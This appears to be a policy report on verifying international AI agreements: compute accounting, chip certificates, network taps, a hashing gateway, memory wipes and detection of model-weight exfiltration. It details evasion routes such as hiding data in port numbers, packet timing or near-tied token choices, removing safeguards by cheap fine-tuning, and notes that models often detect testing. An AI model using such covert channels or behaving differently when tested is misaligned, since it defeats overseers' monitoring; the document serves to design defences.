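If inspectors assume that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak performance, they will expect the declared run to take 56 million chip-hours. An honest developer whose chips reached only 35 per cent would have used 80 million, and the unexplained 24 million could have been used for a secret run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the European threshold. If inspectors assume 35 per cent instead, a developer who secretly reaches 50 per cent can carry out that secret run and still account for all 80 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues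 suggest helping inefficient developers to improve, so that inspectors can assume a higher figure without accusing honest developers. Some governments would object that this gives their rivals useful engineering skills.

Slow, reproducible software makes the problem worse. Donaghy's run used only about 5 per cent of the chips' rated speed. If a treaty required such software, a developer who privately found a faster way to produce the same digits could finish the declared work early and use the chips for something else. Rhyner's results suggest that such shortcuts exist.

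A developer could also pad its declarations by reporting the same job twice, submitting code full of calculations it never ran, or claiming inference whose answers it could predict with little compute. Baker and colleagues propose checking for duplicates, searching the code for useless calculations, and requiring the intermediate results of inference as well as the answers. They expect padded code to be the hardest to catch.

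Cloud companies already hold much of the information needed to account for compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that foreign providers calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the chips' peak speed, their utilisation, the active seconds and the number of chips. The providers would compare the totals with the hours on customers' bills, then report them twice a year to the US government or accredited auditors. Providers have a commercial reason to bill accurately, and customers would complain about errors.

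A government running its own data centre has no customers to bill, so inspectors would need independent measurements instead of billing records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all traffic entering and leaving a site. The operator would later have to match the hashed traffic with its declared work. Inspectors could also use power meters, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place for a given power record.

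## Watching a known data centre for undeclared work

Compute accounting relies heavily on the operator's own figures, and an operator hiding work would falsify them. Inspectors therefore need evidence that does not depend on the operator's reports. They could collect it inside the AI chips, on the cables that carry data between chips and out of the building, or on the power supply. Baker and colleagues propose combining these sources, so that an operator who defeated one would still have to get past the others. The sources differ in precision and in whose equipment each side has to trust.

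### Evidence from inside the chips

Many recent AI chips have two security features that inspectors could use. With secure boot, a chip checks the digital signature on its basic software whenever it starts, and runs that software only if the signature is valid. With confidential computing, the chip runs code and processes data inside a secure enclave. As Gu (2026) explains, this lets parties that distrust each other run an AI job together without exposing their data.

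Baker and colleagues suggest using both features to produce certificates. A chip would sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data, and secure boot would stop the operator from loading software that left some jobs out. With a certificate for every job, inspectors would know directly what the chips had done, whereas with other methods they have to infer it from outside. Programmers have already published a limited version.

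But researchers keep breaking these features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also contains security findings that were reported to Nvidia. Ansari adds that the H100's features protect cloud customers who share a machine, but not the chip itself from someone who can physically tamper with it. As of April 2026 they also did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which includes all frontier training.

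Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### When a rival makes the chip

Even a flawless certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A government could order its own chipmaker to build in a way of signing false statements, so certificates face the same problem of distrust as replays run on a rival's hardware.

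Inspectors might never find a backdoor built into a chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the impurities that control how its transistors conduct. They added no components and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

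Ansari distinguishes backdoors added at the factory from tampering with finished chips. A state with a good laboratory can probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. Ansari therefore thinks physical protection does not have to be perfect, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. That standard would not help against a factory backdoor, which would be in every chip.

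Baker and colleagues think rivals might eventually learn to check each other's chips, using detailed design disclosures and scans of finished hardware. Cankaya would instead have each side check the other's results on its own equipment, so that they don't both have to trust the same complex chips. Cankaya's approach looks more practical for any agreement in the next few years because the chips are already installed.

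### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the checking from the AI chip to a simpler chip beside it. Ansari describes a version by James Petrie and colleagues in which a "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. It could count FLOP, record hashes of the training data, and account for all the AI chip's work to show that it ran no prohibited job. If sensors detected a break-in, the system would erase its secret keys and could blow fuses that permanently disabled the chip.

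Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security designs for this processor, so that anyone could examine them. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Strong physical protection, they say, could take several years. Nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip. Rivals would still have to agree on who makes it, though a small processor with one job should be easier to vet than an H100.

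### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading, and the German exchange has 60 in Frankfurt. In an AI data centre, inspectors could compare the recorded traffic with the traffic that the declared jobs should have produced.

Cankaya finds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping a data centre's external connections would be very cheap. A block of 256 H100 chips, worth about $10 million, sends out less than one gigabit per second when serving customers at full speed, which an inexpensive network card can handle. The parts for a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times higher than this rate implies. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

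Traffic inside the building would reveal more, because a secret training run would show up on the cables between chips. But these cables carry so much data that inspectors could record only random samples. Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping them at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's total cost, and the cost of tapping the cables to its storage at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

Some internal traffic would also be inaccessible. A piece of glass can split the light in an optical cable, but copper cables need electronics that read and resend the signal, and Cankaya expects those electronics to take at least a year to reach production. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with copper. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single pod, so taps placed only between pods could miss an entire frontier training run.

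Confidential computing will make encrypted traffic between chips more common, and inspectors would need the operator's keys to read what the taps recorded. A supervisory body that asked for both chip security and network taps would have to decide who releases those keys and when.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) proposes a way for two rivals to both trust a tap on a data centre's outside connection. Its Secure Gateway Device would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic. The operator would keep the data and later have to produce the data behind any hash the inspectors picked.

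An ordinary tap would not be enough, because the operator could hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody checks. For example, the sender can choose a connection's port number fairly freely, so port 5000 could stand for a secret 1 and port 5001 for a 0. At a thousand connections per second, this would leak about 10 megabytes a day. The length of the gaps between packets could also carry a code. The gateway deals with both methods before it hashes outgoing traffic.

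1. The operator and the inspectors each use their own device to generate random numbers. Each device commits to its numbers before it sees the other's, and the two sets are then combined, so neither side controls the result.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the freely chosen parts of each packet with these random numbers. It keeps a table so that replies still reach the right customer.
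3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most codes hidden in the timing.
4. A processor that the inspectors trust hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hashes out on a separate optical fibre.
5. The operator's own equipment receives these hashes and resends them at regular intervals, so that the inspectors' processor cannot smuggle out secrets by varying its timing or its light.

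Each side then checks the other's equipment through passive splitters, which are made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. They have no electronics to sabotage. One gives the operator a copy of every hash, which the operator recomputes from its own records to make sure nothing else is leaving. Another shows the inspectors what the operator's equipment sent on, so they would notice if it had changed a hash. Both sides monitor the warden in the same way.

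The design assumes that the gateway is the only way data can leave the building. The operator, who controls the site, might also send signals by radio, power lines or heat, so somebody has to guard against this separately. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that the site mostly answers customers' questions, and that the operator keeps all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires. A separate secure facility would have to replay the sampled jobs, and they leave its design to other researchers.

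The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, and that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The inspectors' hashes would take up another 200 petabytes. Compressing the data and hashing packets in larger groups could cut these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

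Larger groups would also protect secrets better. If each hash covered one token, inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the match. With one specialised chip running for a month, they could probably recover any meaningful sequence shorter than seven tokens. Hashing at least ten tokens together would prevent this.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time, but they have not built one. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the site in the storage estimate would send about 320 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built wardens and hashing hardware that run at 100 gigabits per second or more, but nobody has yet combined them in this way or had a skilled attacker try to defeat the result.

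### What the gateway would miss

The gateway makes the results of hidden work hard to take out of the building, though it does not detect the work itself. This barrier matters most for trained weights, because they may fill a terabyte.

Even that protection still has a large gap. Because chips round numbers differently, a replay cannot always show which of two nearly tied tokens a model should have produced, and a dishonest operator could choose between them to spell out a message. The operator could hide only about 0.1 bits per token this way, but a site with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days if the operator controlled every answer. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and DeepSeek's V4 model suggests that a developer can do this at scale without losing much speed.

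Much smaller leaks would remain. For instance, the operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment each answer breaks off. At normal failure rates this would carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly one sentence of text. That is far too slow for sending out model weights but fast enough to report whether a secret experiment with a new training method had worked. A government could also train a forbidden model, leave it in the building, and carry it out on the day it abandoned the agreement. Inspectors would therefore still need to find out how heavily the operator was using the chips.

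### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors outside the chips can record power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Baker and colleagues would use them to look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, drew more power than they should, or produced the wrong pattern of readings. Meters are simple and can be added to existing racks. One meter per rack would be cheap but give only rough readings, while one per chip would require millions of devices.

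At a large data centre, even a small measurement error could hide a substantial training run. If inspectors could estimate total compute to within 10 per cent, an operator with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month at 35 per cent efficiency. Baker and colleagues therefore consider meters most useful early in an agreement, before better algorithms make the hidden compute more dangerous.

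Software can also use power and network readings to guess what kind of job the chips are doing. Ansari reports that one such system identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested this approach against operators who disguise their jobs. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

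Taps and meters can't be relied on without cameras and guards, because an operator could run a cable around a tap or feed a meter false readings. Cameras and guards cannot themselves show what a chip is computing. Data centres already have security cameras, but Baker and colleagues suggest adding cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which show signs of tampering and which inspectors check on site. Servers and monitoring devices would similarly be kept in sealed enclosures, and inspectors would examine a random sample for damage. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms.

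Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors would check for unusual radio signals or sounds and send the inspectors only an alarm. The guards would come from different backgrounds and watch each other, which makes bribery harder.

Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Inspectors who lived near the site would narrow those gaps but cost more. If an agreement limited the fast cables between groups of chips, inspectors could also check compliance largely by looking, without new electronics. Distributed training has made such a limit less useful.

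A further option is to wipe a cluster's memory between jobs. The operator would fill every chip and disk with random data, and inspectors would demand randomly chosen pieces of it against a tight deadline, to check that no space was left for a hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey of the engineering firm Amodo, estimates from early experiments on H200 chips that this would take about 24 hours on a newer GB200 system, because writing to disks is slow. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes, but a model could then survive on them.

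### Checking data without taking it

When inspectors challenge a hash, someone has to examine the data behind it, which may include model weights and customers' private conversations. In Cankaya's working paper, this happens in a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All three get the same data, check it against the hash, replay the job and test whether it obeyed the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if their results match, and splitters let both sides see exactly what goes out.

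Replaying a job requires fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes pairing each set of fast chips with a simple controller that one side trusts. The controller would give the fast chips the job's inputs but withhold the answer the operator claimed. A rigged chip would then have no answer to copy and could pass only by doing the calculation.

The inspectors' cluster could still leak information if it were built to report false disagreements. Each one would send out one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Even a few bits could matter, because the inspectors' machines would be handling the operator's secrets. But the room might hold only three racks, which would make strict guarding much easier than for a whole data centre. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for experts to criticise and lists the secure installation of the taps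 among the unsolved problems.

### What can be fitted to chips already in use

Ansari's readiness ratings have four levels, from usable now to speculative. The table lists them alongside the trust each method requires and whether it works with existing chips.

| Method | What it can show | What the two sides have to trust | Existing chips? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates signed by AI chips | Which code and data produced a result | The chip's designer and factory | Only chips with the right security features | Needs research |
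| FLOP counters in the chip | How much work the chip did | The chip's designer and factory | Only by adapting counters that are easy to tamper with | Needs research |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Amount of work, data used, some prohibited jobs | The maker of the processor and its enclosure | Mostly needs new hardware | Needs research |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared jobs | Glass splitters, guards and their own processors | Yes, on optical cables | Not rated |
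| Power meters | Roughly how much work the chips did | A simple meter | Yes | Usable now for rough detection |
| Inspections | Whether equipment is in place and unaltered | The inspectors | Yes | Usable now |

Most of the key methods for a treaty still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip features, and that getting them into enough data centres would take another four years. If the firms began now, enough data centres would have the features in 2032 at the earliest. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mostly on equipment around the chips.

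### The pilots in 2026

Amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a verification pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Taps will record the rack's traffic, and a method called DiFR will recompute a model's answers, allowing for small rounding differences. The post gives no results yet.

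Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test in which a research institute's own security team will try to defeat monitoring equipment. Lucid, a start-up, is adding the equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at the institute, which runs real jobs on them. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, whether their activity matches a declared list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The security team will try faking power readings, routing traffic around the monitors and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the parties have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

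To pass, the system has to estimate compute from power use to within 10 per cent and detect when someone moves a chip or sends more traffic than the rules allow. Lucid also has to fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find. The check on the loaded model relies partly on confidential computing in the chips, so even a good result would be weak evidence that the check works on hardware from a rival state.

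Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project and calls it "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of the 100,000 or more in a frontier cluster, and the company says nobody has solved how to scale up. It also cites Amodo's assessment of the field, which grades physical security, secure tap installation and the security of recomputation servers as "not on track", and reports that hostile testing of recomputation has not started. Government involvement in these pilots is limited. The clearest example is Lucid's host, a government-funded institute that the company does not name.

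### Surveillance and remote shutdown

A chip that can verify its workload can also be designed to slow down or stop without authorisation. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. In another, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each need regular authorisation to keep working. Such locks appeal to inspectors because they would work even in an undiscovered data centre, whose chips would eventually stop receiving licences.

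Whoever issued the licences could also use them to switch off another country's AI services during a dispute. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist, because a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, would hold this power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, cannot shut down a reactor from its headquarters.

Petrie and colleagues would require approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which the operator's designated chips grant the licences and inspectors monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would learn about every licence but could not refuse one. An enemy might still sabotage the licensing chips, so the operator would keep spares in secure locations.

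Monitoring devices could also be used for spying or sabotage. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on simple, open designs, scan the finished devices and take some apart. The devices would have no internet connection, so nobody could send a hidden command to all of them at once.

Governments could also use this system to spy on customers. The hashes reveal almost nothing by themselves, but the machines in the sealed room can be programmed. Cankaya wants them to look for banned uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, but the same machines could search stored conversations for political dissent. Requiring both sides to approve each program would protect one government from the other, but would not protect the public if both governments wanted the same search.

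Leaving small-scale computing unmonitored would do little to protect most people's privacy, because they use AI through large data centres. Deleting old records would protect it better, but inspectors could then no longer re-examine past jobs with improved tests.

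## Keeping track of model weights

Inspectors could account for every chip in a data centre and still miss a copy of the model trained there. Nuclear inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, because material that is moved is no longer in its original place. The same is true of chips, but copying model weights leaves the original file where it was, so this comparison does not work for them. Copied weights also cannot be recalled.

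Weights are also small relative to the computation needed to produce them. A trillion weights fill a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 2.2 hours. Training the same model might have occupied 37,000 chips for 90 days.

A supervisory body would want to know whether the model in use is the declared one, whether a copy has left the site, whether an operator has really deleted a copy, and whether other copies exist. At a monitored site, inspectors could identify a model with some confidence. They could slow a leak but not rule it out, and could prove that particular machines no longer hold the weights. Nobody has a general method for finding copies elsewhere.

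### Is this the declared model?

A hash can identify which file a developer declared. Under Cankaya's imagined rules for a US-China agreement, developers would submit a hash of every checkpoint and could run only models on an approved list, even inside the company. Hashing is practical even for very large files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes software that loads a model into a GPU one chunk at a time, hashes each chunk and clears the memory for the next. After an update, it can recheck only the parts that changed.

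A matching hash shows only that the right file is on the disk, and the server might be using a different one to answer customers. Cankaya suggests asking a machine for randomly chosen pieces of the weights it is supposed to be running. A server's own memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, and fetching the data from another machine adds one or two microseconds, so a slow reply would suggest that the weights were elsewhere. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this test can tell one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network.

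Inspectors could instead check a model's answers by putting the same questions to a trusted copy, but a model often answers the same question differently each time. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model scores every possible next token, and the software chooses among the high scorers using random numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. The rest comes from the rounding differences that also disturb replays of training, which here depend partly on how many customers' requests a server processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers put one question to the same model 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and got 80 different answers.

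Karvonen and colleagues remove the deliberate variation in a model's output by having the operator and the verifier use the same seed. In the sampling method they study, the seed fixes a random bonus for each token, and the token with the highest total of score and bonus is chosen. A verifier with the same weights and seed can work out which token the operator's model should have chosen. If the two highest totals were 7.31 and 7.30, rounding could have swapped them, so a mismatch would mean little. If they were 7.31 and 5.20, a mismatch would suggest a different model or different settings. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

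In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. When the operator used a copy with its weights rounded to four bits, the method told it apart from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The verifier feeds in the finished text and scores every position at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again.

Smaller differences are harder to detect. When the operator and the verifier used different Nvidia chips, the method struggled to distinguish Qwen3-30B-A3B running at its declared setting from the same model running at a slightly more random one. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens. That version does not check how the operator chose the words, so a dishonest operator could write any text and compute matching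 records afterwards.

The verifier needs the weights. Anyone can already run the check on a model with published weights, but for a secret model it would have to run on a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the cluster, but at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

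### Has a copy left the site?

Weight files are large, so limiting how fast a site can send out data would slow any attempt to steal them over the network. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take 93 days to leave. That limit might suit a site that only trains models, but a site that serves customers has to send out far more, and a compromised server can hide data in its choice of words. The hashing gateway described earlier would record those words, but it would not show whether a choice between two almost equally likely tokens encoded hidden data.

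Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much weight data a thief could still hide in a model's answers in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In their design, the company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate server replays a random sample. At each position, the server accepts only tokens that rounding could plausibly have produced. If only one token is acceptable, the thief can send nothing at that position, and if two are, the thief can send at most one bit.

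Adding up those bits gives an upper limit on how much a thief can send, however the data is encoded. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limit was below 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked thief could send, with a false-positive rate under 1 per cent. If a site sent out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may be worth little by the time the theft is complete.

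The earlier rules do not specify how a security team should combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers. An alarm set to go off at the first token that the earlier rules class as dangerous went off on nearly all honest traffic, and it missed every leak by a thief who did not know the seed.

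Their own detector keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after an answer with a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause and falls after any other answer. They set the size of each change so that honest traffic should not raise the score on average. The chance that honest traffic pushes the score to 200, the alarm threshold, is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. They allow another 0.5 per cent for misjudging the normal rate of mismatches, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

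The table gives their results for a thief who does not know the seed and for one who does. A thief with the seed can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. The last two columns give the fastest leak of this kind that they tried on each model.

| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Median answers before alarm, thief without seed | Leak rate, thief with seed (bits per token) | Caught within 250 answers |
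|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The detector raised no false alarms, but it failed on two models, both mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that rounding sometimes changes which weights a token passes through, causing larger mismatches even without theft and making theft harder to detect. Four models are too few to establish this. The false-alarm guarantee also stops holding when the mix of questions or the serving software changes, so the company would have to recalibrate the detector after an update.

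An undetected leak of 0.03 bits per token matters more for a larger service. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model takes about 260 trillion tokens. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would need 260 days, but the site with 200,000 busy chips discussed earlier would need only eight. Monitoring more than 250 answers might catch some of these leaks, but a short secret, such as a password, could get out long before the monitoring detected it.

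Both experiments assume that the owner wants to keep the weights from leaking. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the log, the replay server and the choice of samples are honest, and that the thief cannot get the weights out another way, such as by carrying off a disk. Under a treaty, the owner might secretly send out a copy, and it would control all of these. Inspectors would need their own network taps and a jointly secured replay cluster before a rival government could rely on the results.

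### Has the operator deleted it?

An agreement might require a developer to delete a model that failed its tests. The operator could show inspectors an empty folder but keep a copy of the weights on another disk. The memory wipe described earlier, which researchers call a secure-erasure proof, would leave no room for that copy.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the software version of this idea to a 2010 paper by Perito and Tsudik. Until 2019, all such methods assumed the machine was cut off from outside help, because an accomplice could store the filler data and supply the answers. Bursuc and colleagues relax that assumption in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) by asking a series of quick questions that a distant helper could not answer in time.

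Amodo used their approach in its wiping trial. The machine computes the filler from a short seed, so inspectors do not have to store a copy, and each piece depends on earlier ones. samdorey assumed a time limit of one millisecond per question, in which the test machine's main processor could perform about 41,000 steps. Recreating a missing piece would take at least 65,536 steps, so a machine that had kept part of a model instead of the filler would answer too late.

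A wipe always misses a little memory, because the machine needs some to run the wiping software. Samdorey thinks the missed portion could be cut to under a gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte), about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. Disks are a bigger problem because they are slow to fill. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 160 mebibytes per second when filled completely. The operator would also have to wipe all the connected machines at once, since otherwise it could move the file between them. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to clear it.

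Even a perfect wipe covers only the machines in the test. An operator who copied the file the week before would pass.

### Does another copy exist?

An unplugged drive holding model weights uses no electricity and gives off no heat, so satellites and power records are useless for finding it. A list of hashes of known models would help only if someone handed over the file to be checked. Even then, changing a single weight would change the file's hash while leaving the model's abilities practically the same.

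Inspectors have a better chance of finding the copy once somebody runs it, but running it may not take many chips. Thirteen H100s can hold a one-terabyte model, and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute exempts clusters of up to 16, so one copy could run on a cluster that the treaty doesn't require anyone to monitor. A cluster that small could serve only a limited number of users, and a thief who wanted thousands of agents would need enough chips for the searches described earlier to be useful. If the thief sold access to the public, investigators could buy it and compare the copy's answers with those of the original. Otherwise they would depend mostly on informants.

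*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all the inference in the world. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

### Published weights, small changes and distillation

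That approach cannot work for developers who publish their weights, because anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Free software lets people run compressed versions on home computers. The Trivium China Podcast reported in October 2026 that roughly 70 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones.

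Once a model is published, nobody can count the copies and its developer cannot withdraw it. Hashes are still somewhat useful, because inspectors could use them to immediately identify a well-known published model found at a monitored site.

Adapted models are harder to track. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. No compute threshold could be low enough to cover such a small amount of training. European Commission guidelines put duties on someone who adapts a model only when the change is significant, so they can fail to cover a change that removes the safeguards. Inspectors could tell from a new hash that someone had altered the weights, but not whether the change mattered, and a registry of every adapted model would fill up with harmless ones.

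Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without copying its weights, by training a new model on the original's outputs. Gomes lists several defences, including secure enclaves that protect the weights, statistical marks hidden in a model's output, and registries of where each model came from. Enclaves would not stop distillation, because it requires only the outputs. Hidden marks might help to show afterwards that one model had been trained on another's outputs. At a monitored site, inspectors could also look for another model's outputs when they checked the declared training data.

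Any international rule on distillation would be contentious. According to Trivium, China now argues that a ban would be an unfair trading practice and evidence that the United States is trying to assert technological hegemony.

### The dispute over restricting release

The case for restricting open weights is that publication cannot be undone. If researchers discover a year later that a published model can help someone build a weapon, its developer can do nothing about the copies. Gomes also cites the British AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes, and that current defences against this are inadequate.

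Gomes nevertheless argues that restricting the release of model weights may reduce safety. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. For most other states, adapting a published model is the only realistic way to run advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments cut off that supply and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels and offshore providers, where regulators see even less. Keeping weights closed would not fully protect safeguards either, since Qi and colleagues weakened those of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service.

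The last argument is weaker than it looks. A company that sells such a service can screen the training examples, close an account or stop offering it, none of which is possible for a company that has published its weights. The evidence that restriction drives use out of sight is also indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows what happens when a developer keeps a new model's weights private. Gomes would instead let weights circulate and govern the chips that run them, but older chips and home computers lack the necessary security features.

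Gomes's argument is stronger for models already published, which no new rule can recall. A ban on future releases would also need China's participation, and according to Trivium, open weights have become a geopolitical position for China. Trivium thinks a major security incident might change Beijing's mind, but expects that Beijing would then close off access rather than share what had happened. A requirement to test models would be a smaller concession for China than a ban. The tests would have to happen before publication, because a supervisory body has no remedy once the weights are public.

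### What a supervisory body could ask for

The body could ask for adequate security wherever a declared frontier model is stored, records of who holds it, and proof that monitored sites run the models they declare. These are more modest demands than a worldwide inventory of every copy, which the body could never show to be complete.

To set security requirements for model weights, the supervisory body could adopt the five-level scale that Rinberg and colleagues use. A system at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A system at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and one at level 5 can probably stop most of their top-priority operations. Rinberg and colleagues propose their leak detector as a way to move from level 3 to level 4. The required level could rise with a model's test results.

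RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how a developer could build a very secure site with proven technology. The design links separate parts of the system through devices that pass data in only one direction. It also requires limited connections, fixed software and tight control over who enters, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A company that updates its software every week and serves millions of people could not easily work that way. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending the security features of AI chips to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could check.

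Custody records would list the hash of each declared model, the sites that hold copies, and every transfer, with proof of secure erasure when a site gives up its copy. The entry for a published model would give the release date and the tests done beforehand. Inspectors could compare a site's disks and a sample of its models' outputs with the record. An unlisted copy at a monitored site would be a violation even if nobody could show where it had come from.

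Security standards protect weights from thieves, but a government could still order one of its own companies to hand over a secret copy of a model. It could do this during training, before the finished model had an entry in the records. Under Cankaya's rule, developers would commit to a hash of every checkpoint as they make it, so inspectors would at least have a hash to compare the copy against if it surfaced unaltered.

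## Checking that safety tests are real

A developer could nominally meet the September 2026 call's demands for testing and independent evaluation with a signed report. Before relying on that report, a supervisory body would have to know that the developer tested the model it actually uses, that the test ran as described, that the testers could see enough, and that the result means what it seems to mean. Secure hardware could help identify the model and record the test accurately. Interpreting the result is harder, because the newest models often detect when they are being tested.

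### Running a test in a protected environment

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests testing models inside a secure enclave that runs only code both sides have approved.

1. The developer and the tester read the test program and approve it. The developer makes sure that it cannot copy out the weights, and the tester that it cannot alter the score.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the tester loads the encrypted questions. The questions have to stay secret because a developer who knew them could train the model on the answers.
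3. The enclave hashes the weights, so that inspectors can compare them with the model in use.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the score, with a signed statement of the weights and code that produced it.

MIRI's *Summary* of the paper points out that comparing the weights could catch a developer who submits a weaker model for testing. The tested and released models can also differ without any cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the evaluation group METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version erred on the side of caution, but late post-training could just as easily make the released model stronger than the tested one.

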